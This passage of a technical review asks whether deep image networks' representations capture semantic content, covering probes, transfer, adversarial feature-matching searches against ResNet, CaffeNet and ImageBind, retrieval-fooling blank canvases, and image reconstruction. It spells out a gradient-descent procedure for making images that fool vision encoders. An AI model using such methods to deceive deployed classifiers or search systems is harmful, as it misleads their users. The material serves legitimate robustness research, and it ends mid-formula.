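# Whether deep network representations capture high-level semantic content

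## What a representation is and what capturing content would mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "fire truck". Most modern ones are deep neural networks, which are long chains of numerical operations, called layers, whose adjustable numbers (the weights) come from training on labelled pictures. The last layer usually computes a weighted sum for each class, using a list of numbers that the earlier layers produced from the picture. Researchers call this list the network's representation of the picture, and they often say it encodes the picture's semantic content, meaning what a person would say the picture shows: objects, their kinds, parts, properties and relations. Whether that description is accurate depends partly on what "encodes" means, because the word covers several claims that can be true or false independently.

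### From pixels to a vector

ResNet-50 is a convenient example because many of the relevant experiments use it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced the network in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Its input is a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. A series of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, reduces this to a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell. The network then averages each of the 2,048 numbers over the 49 cells. From the resulting vector, a linear classifier computes 1,000 scores, called logits, one for each class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction.

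Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, give the standard definition. For an input $x$, the representation $R(x)$ is the vector of activations (the numbers a layer puts out) at the penultimate layer, the last one before the final linear classifier. In ResNet-50, then, $R$ is a function from 150,528 numbers to 2,048, and the logits are $W R(x) + b$, where $W$ is a table of 1,000 by 2,048 weights and $b$ holds one constant per class. The distance in representation space between two images is the ordinary Euclidean distance between their vectors:

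$$\|R(x_1) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

Every layer has activations, so choosing the penultimate layer is a convention. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 networks in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They chose the penultimate layer because it is closest to the output and is the last stage at which a network combines conceptual and perceptual information.

### Why people took the vector for an encoding of content

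Much of the early confidence that deep networks capture semantic content came from reusing their representations for new tasks. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) froze the weights of a network trained on ImageNet and trained linear classifiers on its late activations for other tasks. On Caltech-101, an older object recognition benchmark, with 30 training pictures per class, the best layer gave 86.9% accuracy, against 84.3% for a system that combined five hand-designed image features. When they plotted the activations for a separate set of scene photographs in two dimensions, indoor and outdoor scenes formed separate clusters, although nobody had trained the network on that distinction.

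Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested the idea on a larger scale in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, with 16 networks and 12 datasets. They trained a logistic regression on each network's penultimate activations and found that accuracy on ImageNet predicted average accuracy on the new tasks almost perfectly (r = 0.99). The correlation held only when all the networks had the same training settings. Some common settings, such as label smoothing, which softens the training labels, changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point but lowered transfer accuracy by about as much as the gap between the best and worst networks. So two networks can classify ImageNet about equally well and still have representations that differ greatly in how useful they are for other tasks. ImageNet training also barely helped networks tell car models apart. A network that started from ImageNet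 weights and then trained further reached 93.3%, and the same architecture starting from random weights reached 92.7%.

The other source of confidence was the distance between network activations. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) collected human judgements of how similar images look and compared them with these distances. The distances matched the judgements better than all the earlier formulas did, by large margins, across different architectures and even for networks trained without labels. The resulting measure, LPIPS, is now widely used (*CLPIPS*, 2026). It averages distances over several layers and over positions in the image, so its success is only indirect evidence about $R(x)$. It also yields a single number, which doesn't distinguish a difference in content from a difference in colour or style.

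### Three claims inside one

The phrase "$R(x)$ captures semantic content" can mean any of the following:

- Recovery: the content of the image can be worked out from $R(x)$ alone.
- Distance: images with similar content have nearby representations, and images with different content have distant ones.
- Use: the network's decision depends on that content.

Transfer results are evidence of what can be recovered from a representation. A linear classifier trained to identify dog breeds or indoor scenes from a frozen representation is a probe, a small model that predicts some property of the input from the representation. If the probe succeeds, that is good evidence that the representation contains the information. If it fails, that is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because the probe itself may be inadequate. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) also reports that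 meaningful content can be inferred from image vectors alone, and treats this as a privacy risk.

Information can be recoverable from a network's representation even if the network doesn't use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$, computes the intermediate values $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and outputs a copy of the second. For the input (2, 3, 4), the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. We can read $i+j$ off the first value without error, but changing the 5 to any other number leaves the output at 9.

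The same thing happens in trained networks. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes in an image. This type of network cuts the image into patches and carries a vector for each patch, called a token, through its layers, along with an extra token that summarises the whole image. In the final layers, a linear probe on one token from a patch containing an object recovered the total count more than 90% of the time. Yet when Huang and Chang replaced such tokens with the corresponding ones from an image with a different count, the network's answer did not change. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but moving one object's token from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The final-layer result is a clear case of information that is present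 but unused, though it comes from a single model on a toy task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, suggests one possible reason: a representation may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

A probe can also recover more information from one layer even though distances in another layer are more human-like. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compares penultimate activations with logits on two tests. When probes were used to test transfer to new datasets, the penultimate layer did better for nearly every network and dataset. But in an odd-one-out test, where people pick which of three objects fits least well with the others, distances between logits usually agreed better with the human choices.

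A probe can pick out the useful directions in a vector and ignore the others, whereas a distance adds up the differences along all of them. Mahner and colleagues broke each network's pattern of similarities among 22,248 object photographs into 50 dimensions, then asked people what the top-scoring images on a sample of those dimensions had in common. Of the dimensions that recurred most across networks, people judged 80% to reflect a shared object or concept, with or without a shared look. Of those most specific to a single network, 78% had no pattern that people could identify. Yet these network-specific dimensions contributed about as much to the similarities as the shared ones did.

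### The inference from matching vectors to matching content

Engstrom and colleagues use the distance claim to test whether $R(x)$ is a list of high-level features. If it is, two images with nearly equal representations have nearly the same list, so a person should see similar things in them. A pair of images with nearly equal representations but plainly different content is therefore evidence that $R(x)$ is not such a list. They report that such pairs are easy to construct for ordinary networks.

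How much a pair of this kind proves depends partly on what "nearly equal" means, since a distance of 3 could be large or small depending on the scale. Engstrom and colleagues divide the distance by the length of the vector they are trying to match. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) compares each match with the matches between randomly chosen natural examples, which seems the more informative check. Even a very close match leaves some difference that a sufficiently fine probe might detect. Only exact equality rules out recovering what distinguishes the two images, and even then other content may be recoverable.

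The other question is which images count. Engstrom and colleagues describe the aspiration as one for any input, and a constructed image may look like nothing in the training data. Someone could reasonably hold that distances follow content among ordinary photographs but fail to elsewhere, though that would be a large concession. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started from a white canvas and changed one randomly chosen colour value at a time, keeping a change only if it moved the network's output vector closer in direction to a target. They tested CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, using captions such as "a photo of a irish water spaniel" as targets. After 50,000 attempted changes, the canvases differed from plain white in about 0.3% of their values. Their average cosine similarity to the target (1 means the same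 direction, 0 a right angle) was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs. Results were more mixed for DINOv3, which was trained on images alone. The canvases had the higher median similarity to the average vector of a class, and the photographs had the higher mean. These output vectors are not the penultimate layer of a classifier, but search engines rank images by this kind of closeness.

### Some invariance is necessary

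An invariance of a network is a change in the input that leaves the representation or the output unchanged. Sensitivity, the opposite, is how much the representation or output changes when the input does. Recognition requires a good deal of invariance, because a chair remains a chair when the light moves or the viewer walks around it. Feather and colleagues give pose and the direction of illumination as examples of what object recognition must often disregard.

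In ResNet-50, an enormous number of possible images must share a representation with some other image, because there are far more possible images than possible representations. An input image takes about 1.2 million bits at 8 bits per colour value, while a representation of 2,048 numbers takes 65,536 bits at 32 bits per number. Most possible images look like static, and it doesn't matter if the network maps two patches of static to the same representation. Whether such collisions count against the idea that $R(x)$ encodes content therefore depends on which images collide, and whether a person would say that they show the same thing.

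*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) makes this precise with an oracle, in practice a person who labels images. A change to an image is semantic if it changes the oracle's label and a nuisance if it doesn't. A classifier can err by being too sensitive to nuisance changes or too invariant to semantic ones. This sense of "semantic" is narrower than the everyday one. For a breed classifier, moving a spaniel from a lawn to a sofa is a nuisance change because the breed stays the same, but anyone describing the picture would mention the sofa. Training on class labels doesn't directly reward a network for keeping information about the sofa in $R(x)$.

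### What equality at one layer implies about others

A pre-image is the set of all inputs that a network maps to the same value at a given layer. In a feedforward network, where each layer computes its output solely from the previous layer's output, pre-images never shrink from one layer to the next, because two inputs with equal activations at one layer have equal activations at every later layer. For example, shuffling the 49 cells of the last grid before ResNet-50's averaging step leaves $R(x)$ and all 1,000 logits unchanged. Differences between inputs can also be lost before the network starts. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) describes visually different images, with different correct answers to a question about them, that become identical when software resizes them for a vision-language model, so no training of the model could enable it to tell them apart.

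Applying the rule to ResNets takes care because their shortcut connections carry a block's input around the block and add it back afterwards. Two images can match inside the block and still differ on the shortcut, so Feather and colleagues match activations only where all the branches have joined. The rule also requires exact equality, since later layers can amplify a small remaining difference.

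Equal logits, however, do not imply equal representations. In ResNet-50, $W$ maps 2,048 numbers linearly to 1,000, so its null space, the set of input directions that it sends to zero, has at least 1,048 dimensions. If two representations differ only along those directions, their logits are identical. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) makes the general point that any layer with fewer outputs than inputs has such a null space. A probe on $R(x)$ could recover a property recorded only in the null space of $W$, but that property would have no effect on the prediction, so recovering a property does not show that the network uses it. Showing that two different pictures share logits is therefore a weaker result than showing that they share a representation.

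### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

The best-known evidence of a mismatch between networks and people is that networks are excessively sensitive to some small changes in their input. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a network err, usually by a change too small for people to notice. For example, an altered image of a dog still looks like a dog to people, but the network classifies it as something else.

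Adversarial training is the most common defence. A standard network comes from choosing weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $\mathcal{L}_\theta(x, y)$, a measure of error on image $x$ with correct label $y$, as small as possible over the training data. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the worst loss anywhere in a small ball around it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

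Here $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\varepsilon$ is the radius of the ball. The training program approximates the inner maximum by changing the image in several small steps that raise the loss, pulling it back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. The program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Engstrom and colleagues see this as more than a security measure because people do not notice changes of this size, so a network that must withstand them shares at least one invariance with human vision. They report that the network's representations are much harder to match with an image of something else.

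## Changing one image until it shares another image's representation

To construct such a pair, a program takes, for example, a photograph of a dog and one of a car, and alters the dog picture until the network computes nearly the same representation for both. On standard networks, the altered picture still looks like the dog. If it had to become something like a car before the representations matched, that would be good evidence that distances between representations reflect what the images show.

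### The objective and the search

The picture that the program alters is the source image, $x_1$, and the picture whose representation it tries to match is the target image, $x_2$. The program looks for the change $\delta$ that brings the two representations closest together:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and only the pixels change. No formula solves this for a deep network, so Engstrom and colleagues use projected gradient descent:

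1. Start with $\delta = 0$.
2. Run $x_1 + \delta$ through the network and measure the distance to $R(x_2)$.
3. Compute how the distance would respond to a tiny increase in each of the 150,528 colour values. These responses form the gradient, $g$.
4. Move $\delta$ a short way in the opposite direction: $\delta \leftarrow \delta - \eta \, g / \|g\|_2$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
5. If $\delta$ has outgrown a chosen limit $\varepsilon$, pull it back. For a limit on Euclidean length, this means multiplying $\delta$ by $\varepsilon / \|\delta\|_2$. For a limit on the change to any single colour value, it means clipping each entry to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
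6. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

This is nearly the same as the inner loop of adversarial training, but it lowers a distance instead of raising a loss. To run it without a limit, one can skip step 5 or choose an $\varepsilon$ too large to have any effect. Engstrom and colleagues took 10,000 steps of size 1 with a radius $\varepsilon$ of 1,000. The colour values in their images lie between 0 and 1, so no two images can be more than $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ apart, and the radius had no effect.

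They judge success by the normalised distance:

$$\frac{\|R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2)\|_2}{\|R(x_2)\|_2}$$

A value of 0 is an exact match. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) minimises this ratio directly, which has the same solutions as minimising the numerator because the denominator is constant. The ratio is a little hard to interpret on its own because the search may start from a fairly low value. ResNet-50's penultimate activations are never negative, so the vectors of two unrelated photographs already point in somewhat similar directions. If we instead divide by the starting distance, $\|R(x_1) - R(x_2)\|_2$, every search starts at 1 and the result is the share of the original gap that remains.

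### The first experiments, on CaffeNet

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, introduced the method and measured that remaining share. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes it as a modified version of an older attack that aimed at the class label. Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier whose penultimate layer, FC7, has 4,096 numbers. Sabour and colleagues let no colour value change by more than 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which they found left negligible visible distortion. (Spread over a whole image, that still allows a Euclidean length of about 15 on the 0-to-1 scale, five times the radius Engstrom and colleagues used for adversarial training.)

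The objective does not use class labels, but across 100 random source-target pairs, CaffeNet assigned the altered image the target's class in 95 cases and the source's class in none. Several other networks assigned the target's class in 97 to 100% of cases.

The average share of the gap that remained depended on the layer and on the limit:

| Layer and weights | Limit 5 | Limit 10 | Limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
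| FC7, trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| FC7, random orthonormal weights | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| FC7, ordinary random weights | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Second convolutional layer, trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.45 |

Matching another image's representation is much easier in later layers than in early ones. It also works in untrained networks, so Sabour and colleagues suggested that the architecture itself may be partly responsible.

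Sabour and colleagues then tested whether the altered images' representations were unusual in a way that would reveal the alteration. A larger test used more than 20,000 pairs, though these combined only 20 source images with thousands of targets. Only 8% of the altered images were closer to their own source than two images of the source's class typically are to each other. In another test, the altered image and the target had the same three nearest neighbours among natural images in 71% of pairs on CaffeNet and 87% on GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier. Sabour and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian distribution to some of the target's neighbours and calculated how probable the altered image's representation was under it. By this measure, and by a second one based on directions, the representation looked like an ordinary member of the neighbourhood.

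Ordinary adversarial examples, which are made only to produce a wrong label, fit in much less well. They also preserve more of the source image's activation pattern in FC7, a late layer of CaffeNet. When an image was altered to match another's representation, the share of units active for both the source and the altered image, out of those active for either, was 78% in the first convolutional layer, 33% in the fifth, and 12% in FC7. For ordinary adversarial examples, the FC7 figure was 39%.

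However, the pairs are specific to one network. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images, but usually not as the target's class.

### ResNet-50 without a limit

Engstrom and colleagues repeated the experiment on standard ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet (76.1% accuracy) and another on Restricted ImageNet (98.0% accuracy), which merges some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. They drew sources and targets at random from the test images and put no effective limit on $\delta$, so the search could have redrawn the whole picture. The altered images still tended to look almost identical to their sources on both datasets. When they limited $\delta$ to a small change, the standard network's representation of the altered image still came close to the target's.

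Their evidence that the altered images look like the sources is a set of example pictures, which readers can judge by eye. Nanda and colleagues instead asked crowd workers, although their searches started from random noise rather than photographs. The workers saw the result of a search and chose whether it looked more like the starting image or the target. They chose the target 5.3% of the time for a standard ResNet-50 and never for two other standard ImageNet networks.

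### Vision transformers and newer encoders

CaffeNet and ResNet-50 are both convolutional and learned from class labels, so either property might have caused the effect. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, tested ImageBind, a model that maps images, text and other kinds of data to vectors in one shared space. Its image encoder is a CLIP vision transformer with 630 million weights that outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers. They used plain gradient descent to reduce the squared distance between the altered image's vector and the target's. Step sizes from 0.001 to 0.09 all worked, with the smallest taking about 25,000 steps and the largest about 3,000. The altered images were visually indistinguishable from their sources, but ImageBind classified them as the targets. The same procedure worked on five other vision transformers: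 BEiT, DeiT, Swin, ViTMAE and ViTMSN.

Salman and colleagues also examined why so little change is enough. The Jacobian is a table of how fast each output number changes with each colour value, and for ImageBind it has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns. There are therefore at least 149,504 independent directions, known as null-space directions, in which a small change to the image has almost no effect on the output. The output changed about 100 times faster in the directions the search followed than in random directions, and about 10,000 times faster than in the null-space directions.

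A follow-up by Salman, Shams and colleagues (2024), *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models*, covered all of Imagenette, a set of 13,394 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. ImageBind classified 99.38% of the originals correctly. For each class, Salman and colleagues chose as the target the photograph whose representation was closest to the class average. They then searched for changes to each photograph that would make its representation match the target of each of the nine other classes, about 120,000 searches in total. All of them succeeded without a visible change, and ImageBind's accuracy on the altered images was 0%. That figure describes the worst case by design, so it doesn't estimate how often ImageBind errs in ordinary use. It does show that the earlier results didn't depend on a lucky choice of pictures.

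The nearly blank canvases that Gupta and colleagues made extend the evidence to DINOv3, though they are a different kind of match. A search succeeds if the canvas is more similar to its intended target than to any of 999 others. On CLIP, searches succeeded for 94.1% of ImageNet captions. On DINOv3, where the targets were average vectors of image classes, the success rate fell with model size, from 96.5% for the small version to 85.8% for the base version and 72.5% for the large one.

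These canvases rank first but are still far from their targets. For two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity $c$, the normalised distance is $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$, so the canvases' average similarity of 0.33 to CLIP captions corresponds to a distance of about 1.16. Gupta and colleagues also found that individual images were substantially harder targets for CLIP than captions. The canvases are good evidence against trusting similarity scores, but ImageBind's altered photographs are stronger evidence that two different pictures can have nearly the same vector.

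### A worked example

Why does a search with no limit stay so close to where it started? A "network" with three inputs and one output is enough to show the mechanism:

$$R(x) = x_1 + 20\,x_3$$

In this example, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are properties of a single image. The first two are properties anyone can see, such as whether the image contains a dog and whether it contains a sofa. The third is the strength of a pattern too faint to notice. The source image is $a = (0, 0, 0)$, with $R(a) = 0$, and the target image is $b = (1, 1, 0)$, with $R(b) = 1$.

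To match the target, a change $\delta$ must satisfy $\delta_1 + 20\,\delta_3 = 1$. The shortest one points along the weights $(1, 0, 20)$:

$$\delta = \frac{(1, 0, 20)}{1^2 + 20^2} \approx (0.0025,\; 0,\; 0.05)$$

The change $\delta$ has a length of about 0.05. The altered source, $a' = a + \delta$, has exactly the target's representation but still contains no dog or sofa.

Gradient descent finds this solution even with no limit on the size of the change. The gradient of the squared error always points along $(1, 0, 20)$, so nearly all of each step goes into the faint pattern and none goes into $x_2$. The search reaches a match long before the visible properties change much. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction as the image changes, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, but the unlimited searches on ResNet-50 behave much like this example.

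Real networks differ in how closely they follow this linear account. Salman and colleagues found that ImageBind's output changed roughly linearly along the path from a source to its altered version. Sabour and colleagues replaced CaffeNet with its linear approximation around the source and repeated the search. The resulting images closed no more than about 20% of the distance to the target representation, so the full search must have relied on the network's nonlinearity.

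### Too sensitive or too invariant

The altered source and the target differ by

$$b - a' \approx (0.9975,\; 1,\; -0.05)$$

This vector has a length of about 1.41 and lies in the null space of $R$, because $0.9975 - 20 \times 0.049875 = 0$. An invisible change of length 0.05, from $a$ to $a'$, moves the representation from 0 to 1, while the change from $b$ to $a'$, which is 28 times as long and removes both the dog and the sofa, leaves it the same.

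Jacobsen and colleagues make this argument for classifiers in general. Write $D$ for the network's decision, $o$ for the label a person would give, and $x^*$ for the altered image. With the source as the reference point,

$$D(x^*) \neq D(x_{\text{source}}), \qquad o(x^*) = o(x_{\text{source}})$$

and the network looks too sensitive. With the target as the reference point,

$$D(x^*) = D(x_{\text{target}}), \qquad o(x^*) \neq o(x_{\text{target}})$$

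and it looks too invariant. The image and the network are the same in both cases. Jacobsen and colleagues ran a version of the matching attack themselves, on the 1,000 logits of a ResNet trained on ImageNet, and treat it as equivalent to the attack by Sabour and colleagues.

Fixing one of the two faults does not always fix the other. Suppose training removed the faint pattern from the example and left $R(x) = x_1$. The shortest change that matches $a$ to $b$ would then be $(1, 0, 0)$, which puts a visible dog into the picture. The network would do much better on the matching test, but it would still give a dog with a sofa and a dog without one the same representation. The original $R$ ignores the sofa too, since it maps both $(0, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ to 0, and neither contains the faint pattern. A search for small changes is good at finding excess sensitivity, but it can miss content that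 the network discards.

### Are the altered images a fair test?

No camera would produce these images, so distances between representations might still follow content among natural photographs. In the example, suppose $x_3$ is zero in every natural photograph. Then $R(x) = x_1$ for all of them, and the distance between two photographs depends only on whether each contains a dog. This relationship can fail only for artificial images in which $x_3$ is not zero.

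There is decent evidence that altered images are unusually fragile. When Salman and colleagues added random noise to unaltered photographs, ImageBind still classified every noisy copy correctly at a standard deviation of 0.3. The altered images kept their target's class at 0.02, but at 0.03 most reverted to the source's. The noise test distinguished altered images from originals with 100% accuracy at standard deviations from 0.04 to 0.3. Compression, cropping, blurring and resizing all disrupt the match between Gupta and colleagues' canvases and their targets. Blending a canvas with a real picture of its target often lowers the similarity before raising it, so the canvases seem to sit in small pockets away from the region that photographs occupy.

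This objection has force, but it requires the claim to exclude images on grounds that no viewer could detect, since a person would describe the altered photograph exactly as they would the original. In the tests that Sabour and colleagues tried on CaffeNet, the altered photograph's representation looked like that of an ordinary photograph. Deployed systems can also receive images that don't come straight from a camera. Gupta and colleagues added 1,000 of their canvases to a collection of 1.28 million real images, and for 32.1% of the caption searches the top result was the canvas made for that caption. Finally, the objection doesn't apply to the pairs of unaltered photographs that some vision-language models encode alike.

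### How close is close enough?

Most of the matches are approximate. On CaffeNet, 12% of the gap remained on average at the limit of 10. In a typical ImageBind search, the cosine similarity reached 0.98, which still leaves a normalised distance of 0.2. A probe might therefore still find traces of the source.

This hardly matters for the claim about distance. On CaffeNet, the altered image was much closer to its target than an image of the target's class usually is to its nearest neighbour in that class. If photographs that far apart can have the same content, the smaller distance between the altered image and its target can't count as a large difference.

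Exact or nearly exact matches probably also exist, because the search on ImageBind can adjust 150,528 pixel values to match only 1,024 numbers in the representation. Wherever the rows of the Jacobian are linearly independent, one more small change to the image can remove any small enough remaining difference, although rounding the colours to 256 levels would reintroduce a little of it. None of these experiments made that final change, so the claim that a given pair is indistinguishable to every possible probe remains untested.

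### What a failed search means

A successful search produces a pair of images with matching representations, which anyone can check, but a failed search shows only that a particular program didn't find a match from a particular starting image. Gupta and colleagues found that searches starting from a white canvas usually succeeded, while searches on the same encoders starting from dense random noise almost always failed. The failures from noise therefore can't show that those encoders are immune to such matches.

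Sabour and colleagues had a similar problem with a version of CaffeNet further trained to recognise photographic styles. Matching its class scores was easy, but searches on FC7 often stopped far from the target. They suspected that the extra training had distorted FC7 so that Euclidean distance was no longer a useful objective. Their method also struggled with some low-resolution images and handwritten digits unless they allowed changes large enough to show traces of the target. The falling success rate on larger DINOv3 models is similarly ambiguous. Every search had the same limit of 50,000 attempted changes, so larger models may be more robust, or they may only need a longer search.

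A successful search finds only one of the very many images that share the target's representation. Nanda and colleagues added a second term to the search objective and found that the choice of term could change the conclusion. With a term that favours smooth, natural-looking images, matches on a standard ResNet-50 picked up some of the target's colours. With a term that rewards looking different from the target, matches looked nothing like it, even on adversarially trained networks. A match that resembles its target is therefore weak evidence that all matches do, and a single clear exception is enough to refute that claim.

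### The damage to the three claims

These experiments weaken the distance claim more than the other claims. They show that it is false for arbitrary images in the standard networks tested, but they don't refute it for unaltered photographs, because no matched pair consists of two unaltered photographs.

CaffeNet and ImageBind classified altered images as the target when a person would see the source, so something other than visible content can determine the decision. Visible content may still play a part on ordinary photographs. If the network in the example outputs "dog" whenever $R(x) > 0.5$, its decisions on natural images depend entirely on whether there is a dog, but a faint pattern of strength 0.03 can still make it output "dog" when there is none.

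The pairs weaken the case for recovery least. At FC7, CaffeNet with random orthonormal weights was as easy to match as the trained network, even though it had learned nothing about objects. Successful matching is therefore weak evidence of how much content a probe could read from photographs. But matching does limit what one can infer from the vector alone. In the example, $R(x) = 1$ fits both a picture with a dog and a sofa and an empty picture with a faint pattern. Choosing between them requires assuming that the image is a natural photograph, and that assumption comes from outside the representation.

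## Reconstructing an image from its representation

Reconstruction tests the recovery claim directly by trying to recover an image from a single representation. If the result shows the same dog on the same sofa, the representation presumably contained information about both. But every good reconstruction method also relies on assumptions about what images look like, so the sofa may have come from those assumptions instead.

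### Searching for the image

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, started from random noise and changed the pixels by gradient descent until the result had nearly the same representation as a photograph $x_0$. This is the matching search with noise as the source image. To steer it towards something recognisable, they added two penalties:

$$\min_x \; \frac{\|R(x)-R(x_0)\|_2^2}{\|R(x_0)\|_2^2} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_i |x_i|^6 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} \Big[(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big]$$

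The first penalty keeps colour values from going far out of range, and the second discourages sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Such penalties are called an image prior. They depend on what images are like in general, not on $x_0$.

The network was a close relative of CaffeNet. The search returned recognisable versions of the photograph from the convolutional layers, though these became fuzzier with depth. It returned arrangements of parts similar but not identical to the original's from the last layers, including FC7. For one photograph of a flamingo, it produced several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different positions and sizes.

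How natural the reconstruction looks depends on the strength of the smoothness penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the remaining distance between the reconstruction's representation and the original's as a percentage of the average distance between two test photographs. With a strong penalty, it was 15.5% at FC7 and 8.5% at the logits. With a penalty 100 times weaker, the distances fell to 10.5% and 5.3%, but the images barely resembled photographs. The recognisable reconstruction is therefore one of many images with nearly the right representation, and the penalty selects it over closer matches that look less natural.

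### Training a decoder

The alternative is to train a second network, a decoder, on pairs of representations and images, so that it outputs an image directly from a representation. Its prior is what it learned about images from the training data.

The simplest training objective is the squared error between the pixels of the output and the original. When the representation doesn't determine the exact position of a detail, the output with the lowest expected error is a blurry average of all the possibilities. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, show how misleading pixel error can be with the example of zebra stripes, for which plain grey has half the error of the same stripes shifted by one stripe width. They added two terms to the objective: the distance between the output and the original in the feature space of a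 comparison network, and a term from a discriminator, a network trained at the same time to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs. The outputs were noisy without the discriminator, while those produced without the feature term were sharp but did not show the objects in the original.

The results for FC6, the layer before FC7 in AlexNet (which CaffeNet closely follows), show that "reconstruction" can mean two things. A randomly drawn test image would have an error of 100% on average.

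| Method | Error in pixels | Error in features |
|---|---|---|
| Search with an image prior | 80% | 19% |
| Decoder trained on pixel error alone | 46% | 79% |
| Decoder trained with all three terms | 55% | 48% |

The search finds an image with features similar to the original photograph's but very different pixels. The decoder trained only on pixels produces the image closest to the photograph in pixel values, but the network's features for that image are nearly as far from the photograph's as a random image's are.

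### Reconstructions from class scores alone

Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, reconstructed images from the 1,000 logits. This is hard because training mainly rewards a high score for the right class. The network computes the logits from $R(x)$, so anything recoverable from the logits is also recoverable from $R(x)$.

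Their decoder was based on BigGAN, an image generator that normally takes a class label as its input. They gave it the logits of a photograph instead, along with 120 random numbers, and let the logits set the scale and offset of the activations throughout the generator. The discriminator received an image $x$ together with the logits $z$ and computed the score

$$D(x, z) = (w_1 + W_2 z)^\top \Psi(x),$$

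where $\Psi(x)$ is a vector that a deep network computes from the image. The part with $w_1$ measures how natural the image looks, and the part with $W_2 z$ measures how well it fits the logits. The generator learned to raise this score, with no direct comparison of pixels. All images were 64 by 64 pixels. The classifiers were a standard ResNet-152, an adversarially trained ResNet-152, and a standard Inception-V3, another ImageNet classifier.

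Four people then saw pairs of reconstructions next to the original and chose the closer one, for 64 images per comparison. On the adversarially trained ResNet, they preferred the new decoder to Dosovitskiy and Brox's older one in 87.5% of choices. With the new decoder, they preferred reconstructions from the adversarially trained ResNet to those from the standard one in 76.5% of choices. They preferred the standard ResNet to Inception in only 52.7% of 256 choices, which is effectively a tie. LPIPS, the perceptual distance, gave the same rankings, except that the older decoder scored slightly better than the new one (0.309 against 0.314, where lower is better), probably because it had learned to minimise a very similar measure.

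The reconstructions usually preserved colour, texture and the general background, but not mirror orientation, exact positions, finer background details or the number of objects. A reconstructed hockey scene, for example, could have the wrong number of players. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that orientation and position may be lost because classifiers are trained on flipped and shifted copies of each picture under the same label. What survives doesn't closely match semantic content, since much of the colour and texture is irrelevant to the class, while a person might well mention the number of players.

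Engstrom and colleagues had already obtained recognisable reconstructions from adversarially trained networks by searching without any image prior. But a search follows the classifier's gradients, so the reconstructions might have been recognisable because of better gradients rather than better information. Teterwak and colleagues' decoder doesn't use those gradients, so the advantage of the adversarially trained ResNet in their comparison must lie in the logits themselves. Those logits may still be easier to decode without containing more information, and the comparison covers only one pair of networks.

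Some of what the decoder recovers cannot affect the classifier's decision. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the class probabilities, and therefore the predicted class, unchanged, but with the adversarially trained ResNet it changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction. Teterwak and colleagues confirmed the link by showing that changing a photograph's brightness shifted its logits. The decoder also reconstructed misclassified photographs about as faithfully as the others.

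### What the decoder adds by itself

In the earlier worked example, $R(x) = x_1 + 20\,x_3$ records whether there is a dog ($x_1$) and a faint pattern ($x_3$), but nothing about the sofa ($x_2$). Suppose that nine out of ten dogs in the training photographs are on sofas. A decoder that draws a sofa under every dog will be right nine times out of ten, although $R(x)$ contains no information about sofas beyond what the dog implies. An ideal decoder samples from

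$$p(x \mid r) \;\propto\; p(x) \quad \text{among images with } R(x) = r,$$

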